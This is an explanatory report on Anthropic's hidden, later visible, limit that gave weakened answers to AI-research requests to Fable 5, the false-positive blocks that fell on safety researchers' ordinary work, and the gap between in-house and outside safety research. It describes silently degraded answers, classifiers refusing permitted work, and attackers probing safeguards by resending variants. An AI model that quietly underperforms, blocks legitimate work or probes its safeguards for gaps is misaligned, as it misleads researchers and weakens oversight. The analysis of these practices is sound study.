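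Jeremy Howard, who leads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research while promising to sabotage others who tried. He thought the frontier would keep advancing and power would become more concentrated. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, mocked the idea of a model that would help with research on Alzheimer's disease until the work involved AI.

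On launch day, Lambert asked in Interconnects why Anthropic didn't use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, as it did in the other restricted areas. Anthropic soon adopted that solution. It told Fortune and Wired that it would make the limit visible, apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", and revised the system card on 11 June. From that week, flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and programs using the API would receive a reason for the refusal.

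Lambert praised the speed of the change but thought it only partly repaired the broken trust. Making the limit visible did not address Howard's complaint about who may use the model for frontier research.

### Why a hidden limit does more damage to research

A doctoral student might have Fable 5 write code to train a small model on flattering answers, then find that the model is no more sycophantic than before. Training on flattering answers may not make the model more sycophantic, or the code may have a bug. The student can usually find out which by reading and testing the code.

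When a limit is hidden, the student also has to consider that the company may have weakened the tool. The code might run without errors but use a poor training setting, and the student could hardly tell that this was deliberate, because coding agents make such mistakes anyway. The only practical check is to repeat the job with another company's model, but a better result might just be luck.

A researcher who knows about the limit but can't tell when it applies has to wonder whether it caused each disappointing result. That doubt can easily waste more work than the weakened answers do. If the student redoes one job in fifty out of suspicion, that adds 2% to their work. If a visible limit instead blocked 0.3% of requests, ten times Anthropic's estimate for the hidden one, and Opus 4.8 were a tenth less useful for those requests, the student would lose about 0.03% of their output. These figures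 are invented, but the student would still lose more work to the hidden limit if they redid only one job in a thousand.

Hidden limits also prevent users from reporting false positives, the harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, because users don't notice the block. Anthropic's earlier safeguards often blocked too much, and users' complaints helped improve them. Anthropic could also have widened a hidden limit later, and researchers would have seen only that the model seemed to be getting worse at some tasks.

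The problem is more serious for anyone studying Fable 5 itself. An evaluator who tested the public version's ability to do AI research would have measured the weakened model and underestimated Fable 5's capability. This error is a problem in a safety test because it makes the model look less dangerous.

Some researchers stopped using Fable 5 for certain work before they had suffered any known harm. The safety researcher who wrote that nearly everyone in the field relies on coding agents found that almost none of their friends could tell whether their work would trigger the limit, so they were very reluctant to use the model. Another researcher received two ordinary refusals, worried that Anthropic was secretly weakening the answers they did get, and stopped using the model for that project. They decided to try it again only later, when it seemed safe.

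### The case for hiding it

Anthropic had a practical reason for hiding the limit. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower. Anthropic could therefore release the model sooner and affect very few harmless requests.

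An attacker who sees a notice that a request has been blocked knows the attempt failed. They can send many versions of the request, keep the ones that get through and build on them. AISI had published an automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers that worked this way. If the model always answers, the attacker has to judge whether each answer is as good as it could be, which is slow and uncertain for a task such as designing a training system. Because notices help attackers, the company has to block a wider range of requests, including more innocent ones.

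Critics replied that a well-staffed Chinese laboratory would soon learn to recognise weakened answers, while an ordinary researcher wouldn't. But a laboratory that had never seen Fable 5's full-strength answers would have little to compare them with, which weakens this objection. A better objection is that Anthropic chose visible blocks for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a successful attacker could do far more immediate harm. If visible blocks were good enough there, the only apparent reason to use hidden ones for AI research is that Anthropic had less time to build the classifier.

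Hidden limits are probably harder to get around than visible ones. But a company can only use them if its customers trust it not to use them too widely, and few of Fable 5's critics were willing to trust Anthropic that much. Anthropic's spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives from the visible version while the company refined it. Most researchers would probably accept more false positives in return for visible limits, because they can respond to a block they know about.

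### What a researcher sees when a request is blocked

In Anthropic's apps and in Claude Code, fallback is automatic. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, an Opus model answers the blocked request in the same conversation, and the answer is labeled with the model's name. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the same block because the original request is still there, so Anthropic suggests editing it first. Users can also turn off automatic switching, and the conversation then pauses when a request is blocked.

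The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A safety researcher could therefore trigger a block by leaving a paper about training infrastructure in the project folder, even if they only asked the model to draw a chart.

Blocks cause more trouble in experiments run through the API, where fallback is off unless the researcher sets it up. A blocked request returns a stop reason and the code 200, which normally means the request succeeded. In the sycophancy example, if the student's script checked only for error codes, it might record a blocked reply as an empty answer and count it as wrong. If the student turned on fallback, some answers in the "Fable 5" column would come from Opus. The API reports each fallback, so the student can avoid both mistakes by saving the stop reason and the model's name with every reply.

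Researchers may also pay for refused requests. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and LLM development classifiers block before the model has written anything. It does this to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity blocks at that stage. In a coding session with 200,000 tokens of conversation, one refusal could cost up to $2 at Fable 5's full input price, though much less if most of the conversation was cached. The answer from Opus costs extra. Anthropic says that false positives are least common in the categories it charges for.

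### Whose safety work was blocked

Nobody has published a count of blocked safety research. The evidence is a handful of conflicting accounts that researchers posted online during the summer, mostly in reply to one another.

The strongest complaint about the LLM development limit came from a researcher who called Fable 5 unusable for some work because it blocked anything involving pretraining, even on toy models. The researcher also remembered refusals over unusual model designs. When someone asked for the prompts, the researcher found they had tried fewer than they remembered. In the first prompt, they had asked the model to update their code with recent changes and list unfinished work, and had mentioned wondering about a hybrid design. They suspected that this mention had caused the refusal, but the model refused again after they removed it.

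Both requests came at the end of a long conversation with Opus. Since the classifiers read the whole conversation, something much earlier may have caused the refusals. The researcher couldn't tell what had triggered them, which is a drawback even when a block is visible. Two refusals in one conversation are weak evidence that Anthropic blocks all toy pretraining work.

Another researcher reported no trouble over about two million tokens of similar work. They were doing interpretability research on a model of their own design and on several small public ones, including GPT-2 and two Pythia models with 70 million and 160 million parameters. Some of the networks were untrained. The researcher kept their wording as neutral as possible, let Fable 5 lead, and started new conversations instead of switching models mid-conversation. Their experience shows that small-model research was possible, though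 having to phrase requests carefully is itself a burden.

A third person tried to trigger the limit on purpose. Conversations about training AI were not blocked. A block occurred only when the model began writing about spiking neural networks, which imitate how brain cells fire, so the biology classifier may have been responsible. The same subject caused no block in Claude Code or through the API.

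A fallback doesn't always do much harm. Another user was checking some possibly faulty mathematics in a machine-learning paper when the conversation switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. The work was good enough that they would have missed the change without the notice. But a programmer whose harmless debugging question set off the cybersecurity classifier found that Opus 4.8 lacked knowledge of the technique involved. When they asked again in a new conversation, Fable 5 was able to draw on that knowledge.

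For at least one safety group, the cybersecurity classifiers were the larger problem. A researcher in AI control said the classifiers had recently been a huge issue for the group's work, even on Opus 4.8, and that Fable 5's safeguards interfered with a broader range of that work. This is easy to believe, because control researchers build scenarios in which a model attacks the system it is working on, and a classifier may mistake these scenarios for real attacks. Falling back to Opus 4.8 is of little help if it also blocks the request.

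Blocks also affected people who don't train models or write attacks. A researcher at Forethought, a group that works on strategy for advanced AI, said they were blocked fairly often over about five days of using Fable 5 to review documents and think through arguments. They were sure the work didn't involve cybersecurity or AI development, and thought the biology classifier explained some of the blocks but not all.

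An employee of Apollo Research, which evaluates frontier models, said that Apollo had no version of Fable 5 without the AI research classifiers. A researcher at METR, another evaluation group, said that, as far as they knew, METR had not disclosed what access it had to the model. The researcher added that always having to work under Fable 5's safeguards would be pretty bad for METR's ability to measure AI research skills. METR had tested the model before its release, so the comment was about continuing access.

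The accounts came from people who had something to report, so they can't show how common blocks were. They suggest that the limit that caused the outrage affected less safety work than the biology and cybersecurity limits, which few people had objected to on principle.

### How the limits changed after June

By October, Anthropic described the restricted AI work on Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 as a narrow set of tasks. Its examples still included training infrastructure and chip design, but it had replaced pretraining pipelines with writing kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on a chip, for certain non-standard chips. Since these are only examples, researchers can't be certain that all pretraining work is now allowed. Still, the change moves the limit away from what safety researchers usually do, since someone studying how a toy model learns, for instance, has little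 reason to write kernels for an unusual chip.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company put a similar limit on the cheaper Opus 5.5. Opus 5 has no such limit.

| Model | Examples of restricted AI work | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch | Pretraining pipelines, training infrastructure, chip design | A weaker answer with no notice |
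| Fable 5 after the reversal | The same | Visible fallback to Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5 and 5.1 by October | Training infrastructure, chip design, kernels for certain non-standard chips | Visible fallback to an Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Kernels for certain AI chips | Visible fallback to Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | None | No block |

It is less clear whether the limit on LLM development applies to Fable 5.2, released in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as having strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Anthropic's product page adds chemistry. Neither list includes LLM development, but this doesn't show that the limit is gone, because Anthropic also left it out of the launch post in June. The comparison with "Fable models" on the Opus help page suggests that the company applies the limit to the whole Fable line. However, Anthropic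 recommends Fable 5.2 for running machine-learning experiments, so ordinary research of that kind should be allowed.

The biology limit changed more. In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% but continued to bar work with both beneficial and dangerous uses, such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). That may have removed many of the blocks that puzzled the Forethought researcher. It also shows how much of a hastily built limit can turn out to be unnecessary. Users could see and report those blocks, which they could not have done under the original limit on AI research.

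### The export-control order

On Friday 12 June, a day after Anthropic revised the system card, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order took effect immediately and barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

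The government had never before ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied. On 26 June, the government let the company restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer.

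Fable 5 was available for about three days, then unavailable for nineteen. Anthropic had planned to include the model in its paid plans at no extra cost until 22 June, so subscribers also lost much of that introductory offer. When the model returned, they could spend up to half their weekly limits on it for seven days, after which they needed usage credits. A researcher on a $200 plan therefore had the model at no extra charge for about ten days instead of fourteen, and the tighter limit applied on seven of those ten days.

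Fable 5 also returned with a stricter cybersecurity classifier, which Anthropic acknowledged would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Over the following months, researchers who used the model mainly to write code may have lost more from this change than from the suspension.

No outside safety group appears to have published an account of what it did during those nineteen days. Researchers probably went back to Opus 4.8, which they had been using until 8 June, or used OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The order didn't affect either model. If Fable 5 doubled a researcher's output and the older model multiplied it by 1.8, the researcher would have lost about two days' work over the nineteen days. A fellow on a twelve-week programme would have lost a little over 2% of their output.

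A loss that small would be very hard to detect, because research output varies far more than that from week to week and nobody had used Fable 5 long enough to establish a baseline. Few people could have reorganised a project around the model in three days. The lack of complaints from safety groups is therefore consistent with their depending little on the newest model. It is also consistent with their depending heavily on coding agents in general, because the agents kept working.

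The hidden limit doesn't test that deeper dependence any better, because Fable 5 still worked for nearly all requests and anyone who distrusted it could use Opus 4.8. Measuring how much research would stop without commercial agents would require observing researchers who had also lost the older models. Neither event even gives a clean measure of how useful Fable 5 itself was, since some researchers avoided it because of the secrecy during most of the three days before the suspension.

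The suspension could have been much less equal if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, because it could then have kept Fable 5 running only for Americans. At MATS, an American fellow in Berkeley would have kept the model, while a British fellow at the next desk and most of the London office would have lost it. Anthropic's in-house researchers would have been divided in the same way, because the order made no exception for the company's foreign staff.

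## The gap between outside and in-house research

The June restrictions concerned a model that Anthropic had released commercially. Anthropic's staff also use models it hasn't released, so outside researchers can fall behind an in-house team even when they can use every public model. The gap between outside and in-house research is the difference in what equally able people can get done in each setting. It has four parts: models, computing power, staff and inside knowledge.

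The model access gap is the difference between the models, limits and tools that lab staff have and those that outside researchers have. It can change overnight, as it did twice in June.

The gap in computing power is older and changes more slowly. Klyman, Bao and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* that companies had more than 1,000 times as much computing power as universities. Princeton announced it would buy 300 of Nvidia's best processors in the same week that Meta announced it would buy 350,000. These figures are two years old and describe AI research in general. Safety researchers need a lot of processors to retrain a large open-weight model, but hardly any if they only send questions to a hosted model.

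Companies also attract most new AI PhDs. Nearly 70% went to the private sector in 2020, whereas in 2011 they were equally likely to go into academia or industry. Pay is one reason. Klyman and colleagues put the average computer science professor's salary at $113,000 and the total pay of AI research scientists at companies such as Meta at $335,000. In safety research, outsiders still outnumber in-house staff by more than five to one if the 2025 headcount is roughly right, but small groups have tended to lack engineers to build and run their experiments.

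Inside knowledge is what lab employees know about their company's models and methods that the company hasn't published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some idea of how much of it there is. The study examines whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and development. Over 11 weeks, METR reviewed internal data on unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Other outside researchers therefore can't check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions.

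The public evidence is fairly weak by itself. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when models from other labs are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise hadn't sped up.

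Well-informed outsiders underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, but the AI Futures Project took METR's report to imply 1.7x. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admit in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given that speed-up less than a 4% chance.

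### Do agents narrow the gap or widen it?

On the hopeful view, coding agents narrow the gap by supplying engineering labour that small groups couldn't afford. Suppose a project takes four weeks of thinking and reading and twelve weeks of engineering. An outside researcher working alone needs 16 weeks. An in-house researcher with three engineers, who split the engineering evenly, needs eight. If both sides get an agent that cuts engineering time to a quarter, the outsider needs seven weeks and the in-house team five. The outsider gains more because engineering had taken up more of their time.

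The pessimistic view is that outside researchers don't get the same agent as in-house researchers. Labs have stronger models, get them earlier and can run more copies.

| | Outside researcher | In-house team | In-house advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 16 weeks | 8 weeks | 2.0x |
| Same agent on both sides | 7 weeks | 5 weeks | 1.4x |
| In-house agent makes engineering ten times faster | 7 weeks | 4.4 weeks | 1.6x |
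| In-house agent also halves the thinking time | 7 weeks | 2.4 weeks | 2.9x |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the main point of disagreement. Even if the internal model did the engineering instantly, the in-house advantage would be 1.75x, smaller than it was before agents existed. The advantage exceeds its earlier size only when the internal model also helps with the thinking, such as choosing the next experiment or noticing that a result makes no sense.

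There is good evidence that agents do engineering work. Kirgis and colleagues' agents did the engineering for two whole research projects, and a MATS fellow who had never used a GPU was soon running experiments on 32 of them. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

The Decoder reported that Anthropic has described a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, and that it considers itself on that path. At the lower rate, a nonprofit with 20 staff could do the work of 2,000 people. But the labs would multiply their own work in the same way. Human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and a small group has fewer people to do it.

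Agents help much less with computing power. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. Output then grows with the square root of each, so ten times the labour gives only about 3.2 times the output if the number of processors stays the same. Under that assumption, a university group with the same people and agents as a lab, but a thousandth of its processors, would produce about 3% as much. This estimate is far too pessimistic for a study of how a chatbot answers 200 trivia questions, but it may be about right for work that involves training large models, where experiments still have to wait for processors even if an agent writes the code in an hour.

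### What lab staff get from AI

The figures for AI labs come mostly from Anthropic. In June, The Next Web published *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and Anthropic's October securities filing put the share at over 90% for September. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the trend is more informative than the exact share.

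Even when AI writes most of a lab's code, research doesn't become many times faster, because coding is only part of the work. According to the discussion of Kwa's estimate for Anthropic, engineers who can produce code with little effort may test more ideas while finding good ones about as often as before.

The evidence about judgement matters more for the gap. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with the researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. The Next Web reported that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. Models have improved since, so lab staff may well be getting help with both thinking and engineering. Outside researchers get some of that help too, once the company releases the model.

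Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study, tried to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. AI progress comes from more computing power for training and from better algorithms. If AI doubled overall progress without adding computing power, algorithms must have been improving at least twice as fast, and perhaps three times. In her model, the labour needed grows with the square of that speedup, so it must have increased four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report getting about 12 times as much done with internal models.

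Both numbers are uncertain. METR (2026) examined an earlier staff survey at Anthropic and found that it gave little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Cotra's calculation squares the twofold acceleration that METR was unsure about, which increases the uncertainty.

Outsiders in METR's survey thought AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. That range can't be fairly compared with the estimates of ten or twelve times for Anthropic, which would suggest a gap of at least five times. The outside estimates are from early 2026, when the models were weaker, and they measure the value of work instead of its speed. The Anthropic estimates describe people who build models, and the company's alignment team may gain less. A fair test would give in-house and outside safety researchers the same tasks, each with the best model they can normally use. Lab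 staff probably gain more from AI than outsiders do, but nobody can say how much more until someone runs such a test.

### Five sources of the model access gap

*Model access for third-parties*, a post on the forum LessWrong from mid-2026, gives the most detailed account of how the two sides could come to have different models. *Model access for third-parties* uses "outsiders" for a broad group that includes safety researchers, evaluators, forecasters and grantmakers, but not the general public or the staff of labs that are behind in the race. The author ranks five sources of the gap, from most to least severe:

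1. **Non-release.** The lab never sells its best model, or sells it only to partners such as the military.
2. **Release lag.** The lab sells the model eventually, but its staff have it first.
3. **Safeguards.** Outsiders get the model with refusals and blocks that don't apply to staff.
4. **Cost and rate limits.** Outsiders can't afford to use the model as heavily as staff do, or the lab won't let them.
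5. **Tuning.** Staff can train the model further for their own tasks and outsiders can't.

The author ranked non-release first because, in late June, the public couldn't buy the strongest models and hardly any safety groups had access to them. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reported that Anthropic had by then extended Mythos to about 150 more organisations. According to a commenter, these were mostly technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The author expected models at that level to reach the public within weeks, but also thought it plausible that this would be the last generation almost anyone could buy. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

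One commenter was very surprised by this, because AI companies need better products to keep their revenue growing. The author replied that the chance was perhaps 10%, and that companies could keep growing for a while as more customers adopted the existing models. They could also show new models to investors privately or get government funding. Another reply suggested that a lab might give outsiders steadily improved versions of an older model while keeping the newest and largest for itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have released several stronger models since then, so the commenter's argument has held up so far.

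It may not hold for much longer. Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, November) that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. The sources were anonymous, but some of the models' results are public, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for over 150 years, by an unreleased version of Claude.

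OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. Neither reply rules out a long period in which only lab staff can use the best models. If the companies withhold a model because it is dangerous, outside safety researchers cannot study the model that most needs studying.

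The author thought release lags did little harm before Mythos because each new model was only slightly better than the last, so outsiders could get by with the old one for a few weeks. The author expected lags to grow as governments became more involved and models needed more checking, although the need for revenue would push labs to release sooner. This forecast already had some support. In the week before Fable 5's launch, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release, according to the Center for AI Safety.

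The Mythos models also give a rough measure of the gap. The AI Futures Project dates Anthropic's internal use of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. Most outside researchers had to wait until 9 June for Fable 5, which Anthropic described as similarly capable. The lag from the start of internal use was 15 weeks, or 18 counting to the model's return in July. The author guessed that the lag for future models would be three to six months.

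Safeguards came third, and the author was probably wrong about them. The post says the author hadn't seen outside safety researchers complain of refusals, but several did so in the comments, including one who described the blocked AI control work. The author had expected labs to solve any problem with refusals by checking customers' identities, and thought labs might restrict their own staff too, for fear of insider threats. Labs have been reluctant to share "helpful-only" models, which they have trained to be useful but haven't trained to refuse requests. One commenter recalled that OpenAI had given independent researchers GPT-4's base model around 2023, and another replied that it had been easy to get because few people wanted it. A base model has had only the first stage of training and is much less useful as an assistant.

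The commenters also disagreed about METR's silence on its own access. Some thought it sensible, because special access attracts hackers and leads other groups to demand the same access. Another thought it clearly bad if evaluators had barred themselves from speaking up about a problem with a public model. The secrecy also makes it harder to tell how large the gap is.

The author was optimistic about cost, arguing that if labs sold their best models at no markup, philanthropists could pay even if prices rose a great deal, and could protect themselves by investing in computing power beforehand. This is plausible for a few well-funded groups, but the argument leaves out how much the labs themselves use. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies run their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than everyone else. The figure is offhand, but donors could not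 come close to matching even a tenth of it. If running more copies of an agent keeps improving research, cost should rank higher.

The author put tuning last, expecting that a model a lab had tuned for its own coding and research would do well on similar outside work. The longest comment on the post objects that this applies only to researchers who use a model as a tool. Those who study a model need to train it further, look at its internal states and write the opening of its replies, and the commenter considered this access about as important as access to the model as a tool. Researchers can have one kind of access without the other. OpenAI let METR evaluate a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that lacked the usual safeguards before release, but permission to test a model doesn't include permission to write one's software with it.

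The same commenter argued that most people who now do safety work at a lab should expect to be outside the leading company when the work matters most, because only one company can be in the lead. Even that company might restrict its best model to a small group of employees, which could leave its other alignment researchers in much the same position as a university group. In-house researchers therefore have a selfish reason to support outside access now. The commenter was fairly hopeful about such access, because companies that want to rely less on trusting their own staff will have to build secure ways of using and tuning models, which would also make it easier to let outsiders in.

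### What a three-month lag could cost

The post includes a table of the possible effects of release lags if AI progress speeds up sharply. The figures, from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, are for the uplift in software research and development for AI. The last column is the lab's uplift divided by the outsiders'.

| Forecast date and milestone | Uplift inside the lab | Outsiders 3 months behind | Outsiders 6 months behind | Lab's advantage |
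|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028, Automated Coder | 2.8x | about 2x | about 1.5x | 1.4x to 1.9x |
| February 2029, TED-AI | 84x | 9x | 3.3x | 9x to 25x |
| May 2029, superintelligence | 1,700x | 84x | 9x | 20x to 190x |

Automated Coder is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. TED-AI (Top-Expert-Dominating AI) is AI that is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The author put question marks beside the lagged figures for June 2028.

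All the later figures lie on a single curve. In February 2029, outsiders who are three months behind have the 9x uplift that the lab had in November 2028, and those six months behind have the 3.3x uplift it had in August 2028. By May 2029, outsiders three months behind have reached 84x, but the lab is at 1,700x.

The lab's advantage at time *t* is *U*(*t*) / *U*(*t* − *d*), where *U* is the uplift from its best model and *d* is how far outsiders lag behind. If uplift doubles every six months, a three-month lag always leaves the lab with about 1.4 times outsiders' uplift, however high uplift gets. If the doubling time shrinks to one month, the same lag covers three doublings, and the lab has eight times their uplift. In the forecast, uplift grows 2.7-fold between August and November 2028, 9-fold in the next three months and 20-fold in the three after that, so the lab's advantage grows even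 though the lag stays the same.

Later access to AI could reverse the balance between outside and in-house safety research. If 510 people work outside the labs and 90 inside, as the 2025 headcount implies, and AI speeds everyone up equally, outsiders do 85% of the work. With the February 2029 figures, their share falls to 38% if they are three months behind and 18% if they are six months behind. The author therefore thinks equal access might be worth more than a tenfold increase in outside staff.

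The author expects the table to overstate the gap, because much outside work gains less from AI than software development does. Someone who interviews policymakers won't work 84 times faster with any model. The figures also depend heavily on how steep the curve is. If the same growth took twice as long, a three-month lag in February 2029 would put outside researchers behind by a factor of roughly three instead of nine.

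METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the forecasting model for relying on the length of tasks that AI can complete, because changing one uncertain parameter could move the Automated Coder date from 2028 to 2049. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged this weakness in August and added methods based on coding uplift and company revenue, which gave similar dates. Their estimate of 20x to 32x coding uplift at the Automated Coder milestone is compatible with the 2.8x in the table, because coding is only one part of research and development.

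In August, the AI Futures Project also changed the model to include the time needed to train a new system before a better algorithm becomes useful. This made the forecast takeoff somewhat slower, so a lag would matter less.

In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, the group moved its forecasts much earlier. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, and give a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. If they are right, the large gaps the table places in 2029 could open more than a year earlier, and outside researchers would have much less time to negotiate better access.

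## Would restricting AI-assisted research widen the gap?

A safety researcher criticised Anthropic's June limit on AI research, comparing it to pulling up a ladder because it made it harder for everyone else to catch up. Many people who worry about AI want governments to restrict AI-assisted AI research, the use of AI systems to develop better ones. If those restrictions had the same effect, they would leave outside safety researchers further behind the labs, even though they are meant to make AI safer.

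The argument has three premises:

1. Outside groups depend on commercial coding agents.
2. A restriction would take away a larger share of their uplift than of the labs'.
3. They could not make up the loss in other ways.

If all three are true, the gap widens. But a heavy loss for outsiders doesn't widen it if the labs lose even more. If a restriction leaves the labs with a share *a* of their uplift and outsiders with a share *b*, the ratio of lab output to outsider output changes by a factor of *a*/*b*, so it rises only when *a* is larger than *b*.

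### What outsiders could lose and replace

How much outside groups rely on coding agents depends on what could replace them, so the first and third premises belong together. Switching to a rival's agent would reduce a group's output by perhaps a tenth, switching to open-weight models by 11% to 25%, and losing all AI help by 29% to 50%. The argument is therefore weak against a restriction on one company's newest model, but much stronger against a restriction on every hosted agent.

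Hiring more people could replace some of the lost output. Suppose a restriction cut the uplift of 100 outside researchers from 2 to 1.2. They would need about 67 more colleagues to restore their old output. At MATS's estimate of $40,800 per additional fellow, those colleagues would cost $2.7 million every twelve weeks. Finding 67 people who are ready to do the work would probably be harder than getting the money from donors.

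### Who would lose more

The effect of a restriction on the gap depends heavily on whom it covers, as a simple model shows. Suppose 100 safety researchers work inside the labs and 100 work outside. Each group's output is its number of researchers multiplied by the factor by which AI raises their productivity, which is three inside the labs and two outside.

| What happens | Uplift inside | Uplift outside | Inside output ÷ outside output | Total output |
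|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 500 |
| Only outsiders are limited | 3 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 420 |
| Nobody uses AI | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 200 |
| Nobody may use AI, but labs partly evade the ban | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 250 |
| Nobody may use AI, but outsiders run open-weight models anyway | 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 250 |
| Only labs are limited | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 400 |

The uplifts are illustrative, though a higher figure for lab staff is reasonable. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports a March poll of 130 people on the company's research teams. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

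The labs get more from AI than outsiders do, so they would lose more from a ban that everyone obeys. In the table, such a ban cuts the labs' output by two-thirds and the outsiders' by half, which closes the gap. The premise that outsiders would lose more is therefore wrong for a complete ban.

Labs wouldn't have to cheat much to undo this. A lab with an uplift of 1.5 has given up three-quarters of the extra output it got from AI, yet the ratio is the same as before the ban. If the lab kept more than a quarter of that extra output, outsiders would be worse off relative to the labs than before.

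The number of researchers inside and outside the labs affects the field's total output but not the proportional change in the gap. With the 2025 headcount of about 90 researchers inside the labs and 510 outside, limiting only outsiders would cut total output by 32%, rather than the 16% in the table, because most safety researchers work outside the labs.

### Limits that apply only to customers

In June, Anthropic limited customers' use of Fable 5 while its own researchers carried on. The limit also applied to safety researchers, including those at Apollo Research.

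This restriction fits the ladder argument best, since the labs lose nothing. If outsiders moved to a rival's agent, their uplift would fall from 2 to about 1.8, and the ratio would rise from 1.5 to 1.67. If every vendor imposed a similar limit and outsiders had to use open-weight models for everything, the ratio would be roughly 1.7 to 2.

A vendor's limit widens the gap, but so far only slightly. Reaching the table's figure of 2.5 would take a harsher limit, such as one that all the vendors imposed on most ordinary machine-learning code while outsiders couldn't get enough processors to run a good open-weight model. The June limit was far narrower.

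### A treaty that would bind everyone

The most detailed proposal to stop dangerous AI research everywhere comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects a catastrophe if companies build superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) too soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would apply to companies, universities and governments, and might last for decades.

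The draft prohibits using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train any new model and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025, took about five times the upper limit. Most outside safety work uses far less. Fine-tuning a model with eight billion parameters on ten million tokens takes roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, by the usual rule of six per parameter per token. That is about a twenty-thousandth of the monitoring threshold, counting only the fine-tuning.

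Limits on training would not be enough, because better methods let developers get the same ability from fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could match today's result in five years with less than a two-hundredth of the computing power, and inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller machines. The draft therefore restricts research as well. This would limit AI researchers' freedom, but it is also meant to spare people with ordinary computers from being monitored later.

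The restricted research includes general training methods that would make models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. An international body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

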